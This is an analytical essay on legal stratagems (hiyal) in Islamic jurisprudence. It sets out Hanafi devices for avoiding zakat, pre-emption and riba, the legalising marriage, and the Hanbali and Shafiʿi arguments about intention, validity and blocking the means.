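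Another of his devices uses a circular payment to protect a tenant whose landlord lets him do building work and deduct the cost from the rent. If they later disagree about the cost, the court believes the landlord, because the tenant is a debtor who claims to have paid. This holds even if the landlord has declared before witnesses that he will take the tenant's word. So the tenant pays the rent in advance, and the landlord accepts it before witnesses and hands it back for him to spend on the house. The tenant now holds the landlord's money as a trustee, and the court will believe a trustee on oath about any reasonable expense. A transaction like this is not suspect merely because the money returns to where it started. The landlord has agreed to the arrangement and nobody gains anything forbidden, so it is hard to see what a critic could object to.

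Al-Sarakhsi also refused to let a debtor cheat a creditor with a clever oath. The early jurist Ibrahim al-Nakhaʿi had advised a man whose opponent demanded that he deny a debt under penalty of walking to "the house of God". Ibrahim told him he could swear and mean his local mosque. Al-Sarakhsi was uneasy about this story. If the man owed nothing, he could swear truthfully and needed no trick. If he did owe the money, Ibrahim should not have taught him to withhold it, and the trick would have failed anyway, because the oath of a swearer who is in the wrong takes the meaning intended by the person who demands it. The swearer's own meaning counts when he is the victim of an unjust claim.

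The criterion is less useful for *riba*, because both sides can invoke it. A merchant who sells cloth and buys it back will say he has avoided a forbidden loan and made a lawful profit, while his critic will say he has disguised a wrong. Al-Sarakhsi's criterion cannot settle the dispute, because applying it requires already knowing which result is lawful. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani disagreed even about the part concerning other people's rights, which seems firmer.

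### Abu Yusuf against al-Shaybani

Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani both held that devices for avoiding zakat and pre-emption take effect in court, as Yılmaz shows, and disagreed only about whether a believer should use them. Abu Yusuf objected only to devices that destroy an existing right or duty. Al-Shaybani judged a device by whether it harms someone else, and al-Khassaf followed him.

Their agreement about validity came from the way they reasoned. In *al-Asl*, al-Shaybani considers the last-minute exchange of camels that al-Bukhari later attacked, and says the owner owes no zakat until he has held what he now owns for a year. He gives the same answer for a man who makes the exchange with no thought of zakat. Zakat depends on a year's ownership, regardless of the owner's motive. Yılmaz contrasts this with *istihsan*, the Hanafi practice of departing from the result of strict analogy, for example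 because of custom. In the cases called stratagems, the Hanafis kept to the strict result.

Yılmaz's best evidence is that al-Shafiʿi, who criticised the Hanafis on many points, agreed with them on this one. He wrote that he disliked such an exchange if the owner made it to escape the tax, but that only ownership and the passing of a year make zakat due, not the attempt to escape it. His agreement makes it harder to believe that the Hanafis reached their ruling because they were lenient towards tax evaders.

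Pre-emption is a good test of Abu Yusuf's principle. In one case from *al-Asl*, the buyer sells a slave worth 1,000 dirhams to the owner of the house for 2,000 and then buys the house for 2,000. The neighbour can pre-empt the sale only by paying 2,000, although the buyer has given up a slave worth half as much. By Abu Yusuf's standard, neither party has done anything blameworthy, because the neighbour has no right to the house until the owner sells it.

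Abu Yusuf could defend this by pointing to an owner who decides not to sell, which also prevents the neighbour's right from arising and which nobody thinks wrongs the neighbour. But if the owner keeps his house, the neighbour goes on living next to the same person. The inflated price brings in a stranger, which the right of pre-emption exists to prevent. Al-Shaybani can account for this difference because he asks about harm, whereas Abu Yusuf asks about timing. Sadique quotes al-Shaybani as saying that it is not in the character of believers to evade God's rules through devices that destroy rights.

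Al-Shaybani's standard also explains why the same trick can be harmless elsewhere. *Al-Makharij fi al-hiyal*, the separate version of the book ascribed to him, describes a man who has guaranteed a tenant's rent. He pays the landlord in gold, which the landlord agrees to count at more than it is worth. This settles the whole rent cheaply, and the guarantor may then claim the full amount in silver from the tenant. The book says he may keep the gain with a clear conscience before God. In al-Bukhari's example of the house, overvalued gold deprives the neighbour of his chance to buy at the real price, but the tenant here pays only what he already owed.

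Al-Shaybani's standard is weakest on *riba*. Yılmaz reports that he counted devices concerning *riba* among the harmless ones and therefore considered them legitimate both in court and in religion, presumably because the borrower agrees to the price and no third person loses by it. But a borrower who takes an open loan at interest also agrees to the price, and the law forbids that loan. If the harm test would permit the open loan, it cannot show that the disguised one is legitimate. Al-Shaybani does not seem to have applied the test consistently himself, since Ekinci notes that he reportedly disallowed the plain repurchase sale.

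The legalising marriage is harder to defend. Ekinci reports that the three founders disagreed about a marriage contract that requires the second husband to divorce the woman. Abu Hanifa struck out the condition and upheld the marriage. Abu Yusuf held the marriage invalid. Al-Shaybani held it valid but ruled that the woman does not become lawful for her first husband, even if the second has slept with her. Ekinci connects the last two opinions with the legal maxim that whoever tries to hasten a thing before its time is punished by losing it.

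Al-Shaybani thus upheld the marriage contract but withheld the one effect for which the parties had made it. It is not obvious why he couldn't have treated a gift made on the last day of the zakat year the same way. A Hanafi would answer that the parties to the marriage had put their plan into the contract, where a judge can see it. When the second husband keeps his plan to himself, the Hanafis let the marriage have its full effect.

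### The proofs from the Quran and the hadith

Al-Sarakhsi's first proof is the story of Job. While Job was ill, his wife suggested sacrificing a young goat in Satan's name, and he swore to give her a hundred blows. In Quran 38:44, God tells him to take a bundle of twigs, strike her with it, and not break his oath. One blow with a hundred twigs counts as a hundred blows, so Job keeps his word and his wife is spared. Defenders add a hadith about a bedridden man who had committed fornication and was too weak to survive a flogging. The Prophet ordered a single stroke with a palm branch that had a hundred strands.

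Critics have several replies. Ekinci reports that Malikis and Hanbalis regard the verse about Job as abrogated, and so no longer applicable. According to Sadique, Malik insisted that a beating must hurt to fulfil an oath of this kind. Rafique, Che Abdullah and Fatoni (2021), in *Analysis of Legal Stratagems Cases in the Quran and Sunnah*, treat the palm branch as a special concession to one man that jurists cannot extend to other patients.

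Even if the verse still applies, it proves little. Job's duty came from his own oath, and God told him how to fulfil it. It does not follow that a jurist may release people from duties that God imposed on them. The device also protected the only person the oath threatened, so it easily meets al-Sarakhsi's criterion. It would be a problem for Ibn Taymiyya only if he had objected to all stratagems, including good ones.

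The second proof comes from the story of Joseph in the twelfth chapter of the Quran. Joseph, a high official in Egypt, wanted to keep his younger brother with him without telling the other brothers why. He hid a cup in the boy's baggage and had his men find it there. Ekinci explains that under the law of their father Jacob, a thief was handed over to his victim, so Joseph could keep his brother. According to the Quran, he could not have kept him under the king's law, and God had devised this plan for Joseph.

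Rafique and colleagues reply that Joseph's act was a disguise for a rightful purpose, not a way around a legal rule. Ekinci defends stratagems but concedes that the story does not involve one in the technical sense. He thinks it shows that one may use legal means to reach an aim that is not unlawful. That seems fair, but nobody disputes it. Ekinci also says that Joseph had arranged the matter with his brother beforehand, which makes the case even less like a stratagem used against someone's rights.

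Quran 65:2 promises that God will provide a way out (*makhraj*) for whoever fears him. The Hanafis used the same word for their devices, and Sadique lists the verse among the standard proofs. It is a weak proof, because the dispute is about whether a man who gives away his money to avoid zakat fears God. A critic can accept the verse and say that God's way out for this man is to pay his 25 dirhams. Al-Sarakhsi did not use the verse in his opening argument.

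Al-Sarakhsi used a report that bears directly on the oath device. A man told the Prophet that he had sworn a triple divorce if he ever spoke to his brother. The Prophet told him to divorce his wife once, wait until her waiting period ended, speak to his brother, and then marry her again. If the report is genuine, it weakens the critics' case. Ibn Batta's objection that a husband may not propose *khulʿ* would not apply, because this is a plain divorce, and Ahmad's ruling that the oath revives on remarriage would make the Prophet's advice pointless. But al-Sarakhsi gives no chain of transmitters, and Ahmad's ruling implies that he either did not know the report or did not accept it.

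Other proofs concern indirect speech and small acts of tact. The Prophet promised to tell a companion something about the Quran before leaving the mosque, and did so with one foot outside. Al-Sarakhsi inferred that a person has not gone out until both feet are out. So if a man swears that his wife will not leave the house and she puts one foot over the threshold, he has not broken his oath. In another hadith, a man who loses his ritual purity during communal prayer should hold his nose as he walks out, so that people will think he has a nosebleed. Rafique and colleagues report that the Shafiʿi al-Sayrafi considered this hadith the foundation of the whole theory.

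This example gives weak support to commercial stratagems, since the man who holds his nose must still wash before he prays again. Rafique and colleagues mention scholars who dismiss all the Prophetic examples on such grounds, as either unavoidable exits or sentences with two meanings.

Al-Khassaf addressed the more serious question of why God would have commanded zakat if a simple stratagem can cancel it. He pointed to Quran 2:235, which forbids men to propose to a widow during her waiting period but lets them hint at their interest. He argued that God himself had forbidden one way and permitted another. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a hint achieves less than a proposal. The widow has promised nothing, and the marriage still has to wait, whereas the year-end gift gives the taxpayer everything that openly refusing to pay would have given him.

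### Selling poor dates to buy good ones

Rafique and colleagues discuss twelve scriptural cases. Three are condemned: trapping fish on the Sabbath and collecting them the next day, melting forbidden fat to sell it, and combining or dividing property to reduce zakat. Of the other nine, only the Prophet's advice on exchanging dates concerns a trade. The defence of commercial stratagems therefore depends heavily on this one hadith.

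The companion who received the advice was Bilal. According to Ekinci, he had traded seven kilos of ordinary dates for three and a half kilos of a better kind. Rafique and colleagues report that al-Samarqandi, a twelfth-century Hanafi who wrote a book of stratagems, cited the advice as a stratagem from the Prophet.

Suppose Bilal has ten measures of poor dates. In a real double sale, he sells them at the market price, say twenty dirhams, and then buys good dates at four dirhams a measure, which gives him five measures. If he can get only sixteen dirhams for the poor dates, he can buy only four measures. Once he has the silver, he can go to a different seller or keep it.

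Now suppose that he and a merchant agree beforehand that the merchant will buy the ten measures and sell him five good ones for the same sum. The sum could be two dirhams or two thousand, because the silver goes straight back to the merchant. The price has no function, since changing it would not change the result. The parties have only exchanged ten measures of dates for five, which is the trade the Prophet had just forbidden.

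A Hanafi could reply that the Prophet did not tell Bilal to avoid selling to the man who had the good dates. This is true, and a man who sells to a merchant and then freely decides to buy from him has followed the Prophet's advice. But the advice does not obviously cover a second sale that both men have already agreed on. A judge may struggle to find out what they agreed, but that is a problem of evidence, and Bilal himself would know.

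The plain repurchase sale fails the same test, because the merchant earns his 100 dirhams whatever the cloth is worth. Ekinci himself makes a similar distinction. He reads the hadith condemning the *ʿina* sale as covering only sales in which the parties fix both prices in advance and make them a condition. If they have not done so, and the buyer sells the goods to somebody else for cash, Ekinci considers the transaction lawful.

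Ekinci also offers a less famous proof that is in some ways better. Somebody had given meat as alms to Barira, a freed slave, and she offered some of it to the Prophet, who was not allowed to eat alms. He accepted it, saying that it was alms for her and a gift for him. The meat's legal character changed when Barira, who now owned it, gave it to him. This is a strong argument against the view that a change of owner is a mere formality. But Barira was free to eat all of the meat, whereas the friend who receives 1,000 dirhams on the last day of the zakat year owns them only on the understanding that he must not keep them.

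### How modern scholars read the books

Modern historians have argued more about why jurists produced the devices than about whether the devices are right. Schacht saw them as a compromise with custom. In a passage that Cattelan quotes, he called them "the maximum that custom could concede" and the minimum that theory had to demand, which was a formal acknowledgement. On this reading, merchants were going to lend at interest whatever the jurists said, so the jurists settled for having them do it in the form of a sale.

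Some of the later evidence fits Schacht's view very well. Ekinci describes how banks lent money in the last period of the Ottoman Empire. To lend a customer 100 gold coins, the clerk first sold him a pen, a watch or, most often, a book for ten coins on credit, then lent him the hundred, so that he owed 110. This was clearly lending rather than a trade in books, and the government evidently regarded it as such, since it capped the charge at 15%.

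In the case of the tenant who wants a low rent in the early years, merchant custom puts no pressure on the law. Both the problem and the solution come from the legal rules on how a lease can end. Horii's account in *Reconsideration of Legal Devices (Hiyal) in Islamic Jurisprudence* suits such cases better. She argues that the Hanafis understood law in terms of its usefulness and offered ways out to people who asked for a remedy. The hiyal books confirmed the school's standard doctrine by finding ways out that the doctrine already suggested. Ekinci, who draws on her work, adds that Horii sees the Hanafis as practical lawyers rather than formalists.

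A story about Abu Hanifa, which Ekinci takes from a much later biography, shows the kind of lawyer she means. Two brothers married two sisters, and on the wedding night each man unknowingly slept with the other's bride. Sufyan al-Thawri, a famous jurist who was there, ruled that the women must complete a waiting period and then go to their proper husbands. Abu Hanifa asked each brother whether he liked the woman he had slept with. Both did, so he told each to divorce his own bride and marry the woman he had slept with, and Sufyan approved. Whether or not the story is true, Hanafis could reasonably doubt that Ahmad ibn Hanbal would have objected to this solution.

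Horii also looked for stratagems in Maliki law, although no Maliki book of stratagems is known and the Malikis did not use the word *hiyal* in their legal discussions. In *The Maliki Application of hiyal (sg. hila) in Sahnun's Mudawwana*, Horii (2002) examined one of the oldest Maliki law books, ascribed to the North African judge Sahnun (d. 855), and found many of the same problems that the Hanafis discussed in their books of stratagems. In some cases, Malik or his pupil Ibn al-Qasim rejected the Hanafi device as invalid, apparently to block a means to a bad end. In others, they offered their own solutions, some of which were the same as the Hanafi ones.

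## Does a contract need a sincere intention to be valid?

Much of the dispute over stratagems is about whether a contract takes effect because of what the parties say or because of what they intend. Ibn Hajar noticed that jurists who rank wording above intention generally permit stratagems, and Sadique agrees that the disagreement starts with this question.

Every school gives intention some role. Powers (2006), in *Intent in Islamic Law*, argues that Muslim jurists treated it as a defining element of many acts, in commerce and family law as well as in ritual. Even the schools most attached to wording make an exception for coercion, though it doesn't cover stratagems, because the people who use them aren't acting under threat. *Intention to Create Legal Relations in Islamic Law of Contracts* (Mohammad and Jan, 2024) reports that if a man sells his house under threat, Abu Hanifa and his two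 pupils let him decide afterwards whether to cancel the sale, while al-Shafiʿi held that no sale took place.

### The Hanbali argument

Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim thought that his contract fails all the same. The argument, which Ibn Taymiyya developed in his treatise on legalising marriage, runs roughly as follows:

1. Words make a contract because they are signs of what the speaker intends.
2. A person who uses a stratagem says the words of a contract without wanting what that contract is for.
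3. His words are therefore signs of an intention that he does not have.
4. The contract lacks the thing that would give it effect, so it is void.

Few jurists would deny that words depend on intention in easy cases. Mohammad and Jan explain that for Ibn al-Qayyim, legal effect requires both an intention and words or actions that express it. A man who has decided to divorce his wife but has said nothing is still married. So is a man who pronounces a divorce by a slip of the tongue, or without understanding what he is saying. Ibn al-Qayyim thought holding people to such words would cause a hardship incompatible with God's justice.

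It is harder to say what it means for someone using a stratagem not to want what the contract is for. *The Effect of Intention on the Validity of Contracts in the Four Schools* (Kawthar al-Walki, 2019) quotes Ibn Taymiyya's definition of a stratagem as a display of something good that conceals its opposite. The legaliser fits this definition well, since he displays a marriage and conceals a plan to send the woman back to another man. Ibn Taymiyya regarded such stratagems as attempts to deceive God.

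Still, the legaliser, unlike someone who makes a slip of the tongue, means to say the words and knows what they mean. He doesn't want a wife, but he needs the marriage to be valid, because a void marriage would leave the woman forbidden to her first husband. The parties to a legalising marriage therefore care very much whether they are married in the eyes of God. A couple who marry only to get one of them a residence permit have to convince the immigration office, but they may not care whether the marriage is valid in God's eyes. In an Arabic study of marriages of convenience, Hala Abu ʿAmir connects such residence-permit marriages with simulated contracts.

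Similarly, the merchant in the repurchase sale wants his customer to own the cloth briefly, since otherwise he could not buy it back. The Hanbali critics thus extended an argument about people who never really agreed to a contract to people who agreed to it for a bad reason. They needed grounds for treating the two alike, and looked for them in the hadith.

### The hadiths on intention and on the legaliser

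Al-Bukhari opened his book on stratagems with one of the best-known hadiths, in which the Prophet says that actions are by intentions and that each man has what he intended. Someone who emigrated for God and his messenger has done so for them, and someone who emigrated for worldly gain, or for a woman he wanted to marry, has emigrated for that. In his heading, al-Bukhari urges people to give up stratagems and applies the principle to oaths and other matters. According to Sadique, the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Munayyir considered this hadith among the strongest proofs for nullifying stratagems.

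The example of the emigrant does not obviously support him. A man who moved to Medina for a woman's sake lost the religious reward for emigrating, but he had still moved, and nothing in the hadith suggests that he could not validly marry her there. Ibn Hajar read the hadith in much this way. He took "each man has what he intended" to prove that people who use a sale to earn *riba*, or a marriage to make a woman lawful to her former husband, are guilty although their contracts stand. Sadique adds that defenders of stratagems also cited the hadith, since a man who uses a device to avoid sin can say that he intended to avoid sin.

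A critic could reply that intention decides what an act is, at least in worship. Al-Shatibi remarked that bowing to the ground is worship if a person bows to God and unbelief if he bows to an idol. But the other party to a sale cannot see intentions, as God can, and has only the words to go on.

The Prophet's curse on the legaliser directly concerns the disputed case but does not settle whether the marriage is valid. The Prophet's use of the word "legaliser" is weak evidence that it is. Defenders can argue that the word implies the man does make the woman lawful, but people also speak of "making lawful what God has forbidden" without meaning that anyone succeeds.

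*The Marriage with the Intention of Divorce* (2007), a book published in Saudi Arabia, lists objections to the version of the curse about the borrowed billy goat. Two early hadith critics, Abu Zurʿa and Abu Hatim, found a gap in its chain of transmitters, and al-Tirmidhi reported that al-Bukhari rejected it. Other versions have better support, so the evidence for the curse depends little on this one.

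A less famous report supports the Hanbali position more strongly because it concerns intention alone. A man had divorced his wife three times, and his brother then married her to make her lawful for him again, without arranging it with him beforehand. Another man asked whether she was now lawful to her first husband. According to *The Marriage with the Intention of Divorce*, the answer was that she was not, that only a marriage of real desire would do, and that in the Prophet's time "we" had counted such a thing as fornication. The book names the speaker as the caliph ʿUmar in its text, but as his son Ibn ʿUmar in the footnote that gives the report's source. Al-Hakim, who collected the report, graded it sound.

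If he was right, a companion of the Prophet held that one man's secret plan, made alone and perhaps out of kindness, leaves the woman forbidden to her first husband. This is almost exactly the Hanbali rule on legalising marriage. A Shafiʿi could reply that the companion was only giving his own opinion, but the remark about the Prophet's time makes this harder to defend. The report is better evidence for the Hanbalis than the hadith on intentions, but it is much narrower, since it concerns marriage and has no obvious bearing on the sale of a bale of cloth.

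### Valid, void, or valid and sinful

A lawsuit shows how Ibn Hajar's three positions on a lawful act with an unlawful aim differ. Suppose the merchant has sold his cloth for 1,100 dirhams on credit and bought it back for 1,000 in cash, and a year later the customer refuses to pay. A judge who considers both sales fully valid orders the customer to pay 1,100, and the merchant may keep the profit with a clear conscience. A judge who considers them valid but sinful gives the same order, but the merchant must answer to God for the sales. A judge who considers them void makes the customer return only the 1,000 he received.

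The last of these is the Shafiʿi position, and al-Walki quotes the reason for it from *al-Umm*, al-Shafiʿi's work on law. Al-Shafiʿi wrote that judgments go by what is outward, and that God has told people to deal with one another by what they can see. God alone rewards and punishes people for hidden things, he explained, because only God knows them. He added that if anyone had been entitled to act on mere signs of something hidden, it would have been the Prophet.

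In a hadith that supports him, the Prophet told litigants that one of them might argue more eloquently than the other, and that he would judge by what he heard. If he awarded a man something that belonged to his brother, the man should not take it, because it was a piece of hellfire. So even the Prophet's ruling could favor the more eloquent party over the one who was right, and the winner had to judge for himself whether he deserved to win.

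The same hadith makes it less clear what "valid" means. The eloquent litigant wins his case but has no right to the property before God. If the merchant's extra 100 dirhams are like that property, a court will enforce his contract, but an honest man would give the money back. If the contract is fully valid, the money is his and he has sinned only in how he got it. Ibn Hajar wrote that a contract's sinfulness does not make it invalid in its outward effect, which does not quite settle which kind of validity he meant. Sadique counts jurists who think such a contract takes effect only outwardly among those who hold it void.

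A triply divorced woman would need to know in which sense her second marriage was valid. If it was fully valid, she may remarry her first husband, whatever sin the second may have committed. If it was valid only in the sense that no judge will undo it, she and her first husband will be living in sin if they remarry, though no one will stop them.

Shafiʿis also disagreed about how serious the sin is. Al-Shafiʿi had said that he disliked devices that defeat someone's right. Some of his followers took this as mild disapproval, but Sadique reports that al-Ghazali (d. 1111) and many other leading jurists of the school took it as a prohibition. Ibn Hajar was also addressing sin when he graded devices that use lawful means from obligatory down to forbidden, according to their ends. He was advising a person who has yet to act. Whether the contract binds afterward is a separate question, so he could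 call a device forbidden and still enforce the contract.

Al-Shafiʿi's argument that judges cannot read hearts is a good reason for courts to rule only on what people said and did, which also protects litigants from a judge's personal dislike. The argument is weaker outside the courtroom. Suppose the legaliser tells a mufti before the wedding that he means to divorce the woman the next morning, and asks whether she will then be lawful to her first husband. The mufti knows the man's intention because the man has told him, so judges' inability to read hearts gives him no reason to answer yes.

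To argue that a marriage is valid despite a bad motive, a Shafiʿi has to make the stronger claim that a marriage requires such things as a groom and bride who may lawfully marry and a proper offer and acceptance, but not a good motive. Al-Shafiʿi's ruling on zakat rests on the same kind of reasoning. This claim about validity would hold even if everyone's thoughts were public. The Hanbalis reject it, so the remark about hidden things does not settle the matter by itself.

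Ibn al-Qayyim's comparison of al-Shafiʿi to a judge who believes respectable witnesses clears al-Shafiʿi of approving of deceit. Ibn al-Qayyim also wanted it to show that al-Shafiʿi's permission lapses once the deceit is known, as a judge stops relying on a witness when he learns that the man lied. But a lying witness misleads the court about what happened, whereas the merchant really did sell the cloth and buy it back. A judge who discovers the merchant's motive still knows that the sales took place. Ibn Hajar, who summarised Ibn al-Qayyim's long discussion before giving his own view, could therefore accept everything in it about deceit and still treat the contract as valid.

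### If a joke can make a marriage

Another hadith poses the hardest problem for the Hanbali argument. In it, the Prophet says that three things count as serious whether people say them in earnest or in jest: marriage, divorce, and taking back a divorced wife. A man who says the words of marriage as a joke is therefore married if the other side accepts, witnesses are present, and the other requirements are met.

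The joker wants a marriage even less than the legaliser does, since he doesn't want it even for a day or for anyone's benefit. If words bind because they are signs of an intention, yet the joker's words bind him without one, it is hard to see why the legaliser's should not bind him too.

Mohammad and Jan report that Ibn al-Qayyim explained why jokes are binding by distinguishing whether people intend to speak and whether they intend the legal effect of what they say. Someone who intends neither, such as a man who makes a slip of the tongue, is not bound. Someone who intends both is bound, and so is a joker, who intends to speak but not to bring about the effect. In Ibn al-Qayyim's view, a person is responsible for the cause, which is the words, and the law determines the effect regardless of his wishes. The joker is bound because he chose to say the words and knew what they meant.

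That account explains why the joker's marriage is valid, but it seems to make the legaliser's valid too. He also supplied the cause, because he chose to say the words and knew what they meant.

The critics answer that the joker and the legaliser have different aims. The joker does not want to be married, but he is not using the marriage to get something that conflicts with it, so the law can give his words their usual effects. The legaliser marries in order to return the woman to her former husband, an aim opposed to marriage. In this respect he is like a man who agrees to a contract under torture. That man also speaks deliberately and understands his words, but he says them to make the pain stop, and Ibn al-Qayyim did not hold him to them.

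This difference is real but smaller than the critics needed. A joker normally has an aim opposed to marriage too, since he expects to stay unmarried. The man under torture is not bound by his contract because he had no free choice, which Mohammad and Jan give as Ibn al-Qayyim's own reason. The legaliser has an ulterior aim, as the torture victim does, but he chose freely and in some cases was paid.

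Another defence of the different results is that the law denies each man what he wanted. The joker wanted his words to have no consequences, so the marriage binds him. The legaliser wanted to make the woman lawful for her first husband again, so his marriage does not have that effect. This is a sensible policy, since it would discourage both kinds of insincere marriage and stops a man from escaping a marriage he regrets by claiming that he was joking. But it relies on the damage that insincere marriages do rather than on the idea that words are signs of intention, and it would work equally well if words bound people regardless of what they meant.

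It doesn't fully support the Hanbali conclusion either. The law can frustrate the legaliser by barring the woman from returning to her first husband, without dissolving the second marriage. Al-Shaybani took this view of a marriage whose contract states the plan. His ruling fits the hadith on jest more neatly than the Hanbali one does, because it holds both the joker and the legaliser to their words, while the Hanbalis hold only the joker to his.

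The hadith causes them less trouble in commerce. Mohammad and Jan describe one view on which the law generally enforces words that people do not mean seriously, and another on which it disregards them except in a few cases such as marriage, divorce and taking back a wife. A jurist who holds the second view can say that these exceptions come from the hadith and that an ordinary sale requires the parties to mean it. Alwan (2024), in *The Jurisprudential Rulings Related to the Jest of One Party*, considers the harder case in which one party to a sale is joking and the other accepts in earnest. The earnest party has some claim to protection because he relied on what he heard. In a repurchase sale nobody needs this protection, since both parties know that neither wants the cloth.

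The critics may therefore have chosen the wrong leading example. Their argument from intention is weakest for the legalising marriage, to which Ibn Taymiyya devoted his treatise, and stronger for the sale that works as a loan. Even there the argument is incomplete, because the merchant, unlike someone who makes a sale in jest, intends to be bound and would go to court to enforce the contract.

Mohammad and Jan find that some Shafiʿis and Hanbalis did not hold a joking donor to his gift, but that Ibn al-Qayyim apparently did, provided the other conditions for a gift were met. If a joking donor loses his property, so should the man who actually hands 1,000 dirhams to a friend on the last day of the zakat year to avoid the tax. The friend could then keep the money, and people would soon stop using the device. But the donor would still have avoided 25 dirhams of tax, so a critic who wants the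 poor to have them needs a reason other than the donor's insincerity to treat the gift as void.

### How a court could prove an intention

As al-Walki describes the Maliki and Hanbali position, a contract is void if it is established that one or both parties used it to reach something forbidden. This is difficult to establish, because a man who marries a triply divorced woman in good faith, quarrels with her after a week and divorces her has outwardly done the same things as a legaliser. She may return to her first husband if the second marriage was in good faith, but not if the second husband was a legaliser, and he may be the only person who knows his intention.

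Jurists who make validity depend on a private intention have to decide whom to believe, and a mistake can harm the couple. If a judge wrongly decides that the man was a legaliser, he breaks up a lawful remarriage. If the man confesses ten years later that he had always planned the divorce, a couple who knew nothing about it learn that their remarriage was never valid. He might be telling the truth, or he might be lying because he holds a grudge against them. A rule that ignores private intentions avoids this problem.

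Ibn Rushd (d. 1198), the Maliki judge and philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, thought that a learned jurist could judge intentions from the circumstances. In a passage that al-Walki quotes, he considers a husband who may be marrying to harm his heirs, since a new wife takes a share of the estate. The jurist should let him marry if the circumstances indicate that he means well, and prevent the marriage if they indicate that he means to harm his heirs. Ibn Rushd admitted that nobody can set an exact limit for this, and compared it to medicine, where the same treatment may help or hurt and the practitioner has to rely on his skill.

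The comparison also extends to the risk of error, since even skilled doctors make mistakes. Some judges have neither skill nor scruples. Ibn Rushd's jurist also acts before the marriage takes place, when an error would only prevent a wedding. Declaring a marriage void after the couple have lived together and had children is much more serious.

Some stratagems leave clearer evidence of intent than others. A merchant who has sold and bought back the same bale of cloth forty times, without it ever leaving his shelf, evidently does not intend a real sale. A man who has married and divorced six triply divorced women in a year, for a fee each time, evidently does not intend a lasting marriage. A single credit sale followed by a resale is more ambiguous, because people do change their minds. For credit sales, the Malikis avoided this problem by forbidding the suspicious pattern itself.

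Courts already consider more than the literal words in ordinary business. In an example from Mohammad and Jan, a man takes a car without paying for it and later hands the seller a bag of gold coins, saying he is "entrusting" it to him. Taken literally, this would make the coins a deposit for safekeeping, which the seller could not sell to recover the price. A jurist who considers the whole situation concludes that the coins are security for the debt, following the maxim that contracts are judged by purposes and meanings, not words and forms.

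The example shows that the maxim supports the Hanbalis less than it seems to. The jurist is working out what the buyer meant by "entrust", but when the merchant says that he is selling the cloth, everybody knows what he means by "sell". The Majalla, the nineteenth-century Ottoman code of Hanafi civil law, also contains a rule that an inference has no weight against an explicit statement. A Hanafi judge could apply both maxims without contradiction, using the circumstances to interpret a doubtful word and keeping to the word when it was clear.

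If, however, the merchant and his customer agreed on both sales in advance, the judge can apply the maxim to the whole arrangement, because the parties themselves made the second sale part of the bargain. They agreed to exchange 1,000 dirhams now for 1,100 in a year, with the cloth as the means of doing so. The judge does not need to ask whether they were sincere. People state an agreement to each other, so witnesses can hear it and the parties can write it down. Even a judge who follows al-Shafiʿi's rule about outward things could take it into account.

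If a sale contract requires the customer to sell the cloth back to the merchant, a judge can rule on that term. If the two men agreed on the resale the evening before and left it out of the contract, a jurist who looks only at the contract's terms will find an ordinary sale. The parties can therefore protect their arrangement by not mentioning it when they make the contract, and a merchant with legal advice will know to do this.

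The Majalla has a rule that could close this gap, although it was not written to stop stratagems: what is customary counts as if the parties had stipulated it. If everyone in a market knows that a certain merchant sells cloth on credit only to buy it back at once, a judge could treat the resale as a term of the first sale without a witness to any conversation. This would work against professional lenders because their habits are public.

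It would not affect the man who married his brother's former wife without telling his brother why, because he had made no agreement and one marriage is not a custom. The companion could rule against him because the questioner had explained what the man was trying to do. Without that explanation, the companion would have heard only that a woman had remarried and been divorced, and he would have had no reason to forbid her to return to her first husband.

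## Does a stratagem defeat the purpose of the law?

Ibn al-Qayyim also argued that God forbids things because they do harm, so a forbidden act remains forbidden under a new name or form if it still does the same harm. He makes this argument in *Iʿlam al-muwaqqiʿin* alongside his discussion of intention. A judge who accepts it can assess an arrangement by its effects on people, without having to determine their motives.

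The question is easy when a stratagem changes only the name of an act. Muhammad al-Faqih, in *al-Hiyal al-fiqhiyya* ("Legal Stratagems"), gives two present-day examples. One is a bribe that the giver calls a gift. In the other, a man selling his car at auction has friends bid up the price, though they don't want the car. They call this cooperation, but the buyer still overpays by the same amount.

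Legal forms are a harder case, because a form can have real effects. A wedding makes a woman lawful to a man, but it also obliges him to support her and gives their children a lawful father. Ibn al-Qayyim therefore has to show that the disputed devices, unlike a wedding, change nothing that matters.

He can show this best with the repurchase sale, which leaves the customer with 1,000 dirhams and a debt of 1,100, just as an open loan at 10% would. If debts of that kind ruin poor men, this one will too. The customer may also have to pay a broker's fee on each of the two sales. If each fee is 5 dirhams, the customer goes home with 990 dirhams and still owes 1,100, so the money costs him over 11%. A lawgiver who wanted to protect borrowers would hardly forbid the loan and permit a sale that costs them more.

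A defender could answer that the sale at least protects the borrower from a growing debt, because the merchant may not raise the agreed price if the customer pays late. But the two men can get around this by repeating the device. If the customer has no money at the end of the year, the merchant sells him another bale for 1,210 dirhams on credit and buys it back for 1,100 in cash, which the customer uses to pay off the first debt. He now owes 1,210, the same amount he would owe after two years at 10% compound interest.

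The argument also fits the year-end gift, which costs the poor 25 dirhams. It fits much less well when a couple use a divorce to escape an oath. They wrong nobody, and the device protects the wife from a divorce she doesn't want, so a critic needs a different reason to object.

Ibn al-Qayyim thought the damage went far beyond individual borrowers. His chapter on stratagems in *Ighathat al-lahfan* takes up about 250 pages of the 2019 edition, whose editor, Muhammad ʿUzayr Shams, quotes Ibn al-Qayyim's apology for the chapter's length. Ibn al-Qayyim believed that Islam had suffered most from people who cheat in practical matters and people who twist doctrine, and that all corruption in religion came from them. This is a wild exaggeration, but it helps to explain why he was not content to call the devices sinful and leave them in force.

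### Closing the roads to a harm

The Malikis ban suspicious credit sales under the doctrine of blocking the means (*sadd al-dharaʾiʿ*), which forbids lawful acts that lead to forbidden ones. Ibn al-Qayyim also accepted this doctrine. In *The Rule of Blocking the Means*, a thesis on family law, Muʿadh ʿUthman (2022) records that *dhariʿa*, the Arabic word for a means, also referred to a camel that a hunter walked beside to hide from his prey until he was close enough to shoot.

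Some acts lead to harm by their nature, as drinking wine leads to drunkenness. Blocking the means also applies to acts that exist for a good or harmless end but that people turn to a bad one, intentionally or not. ʿUthman quotes Ibn al-Qayyim's examples of both. A man who marries a woman to make her lawful for her former husband misuses marriage intentionally. A Muslim who insults the gods of idolaters in front of them may only mean to defend his religion, but they are likely to insult God in return. In such cases Ibn al-Qayyim asked whether the act's benefit outweighed its harm.

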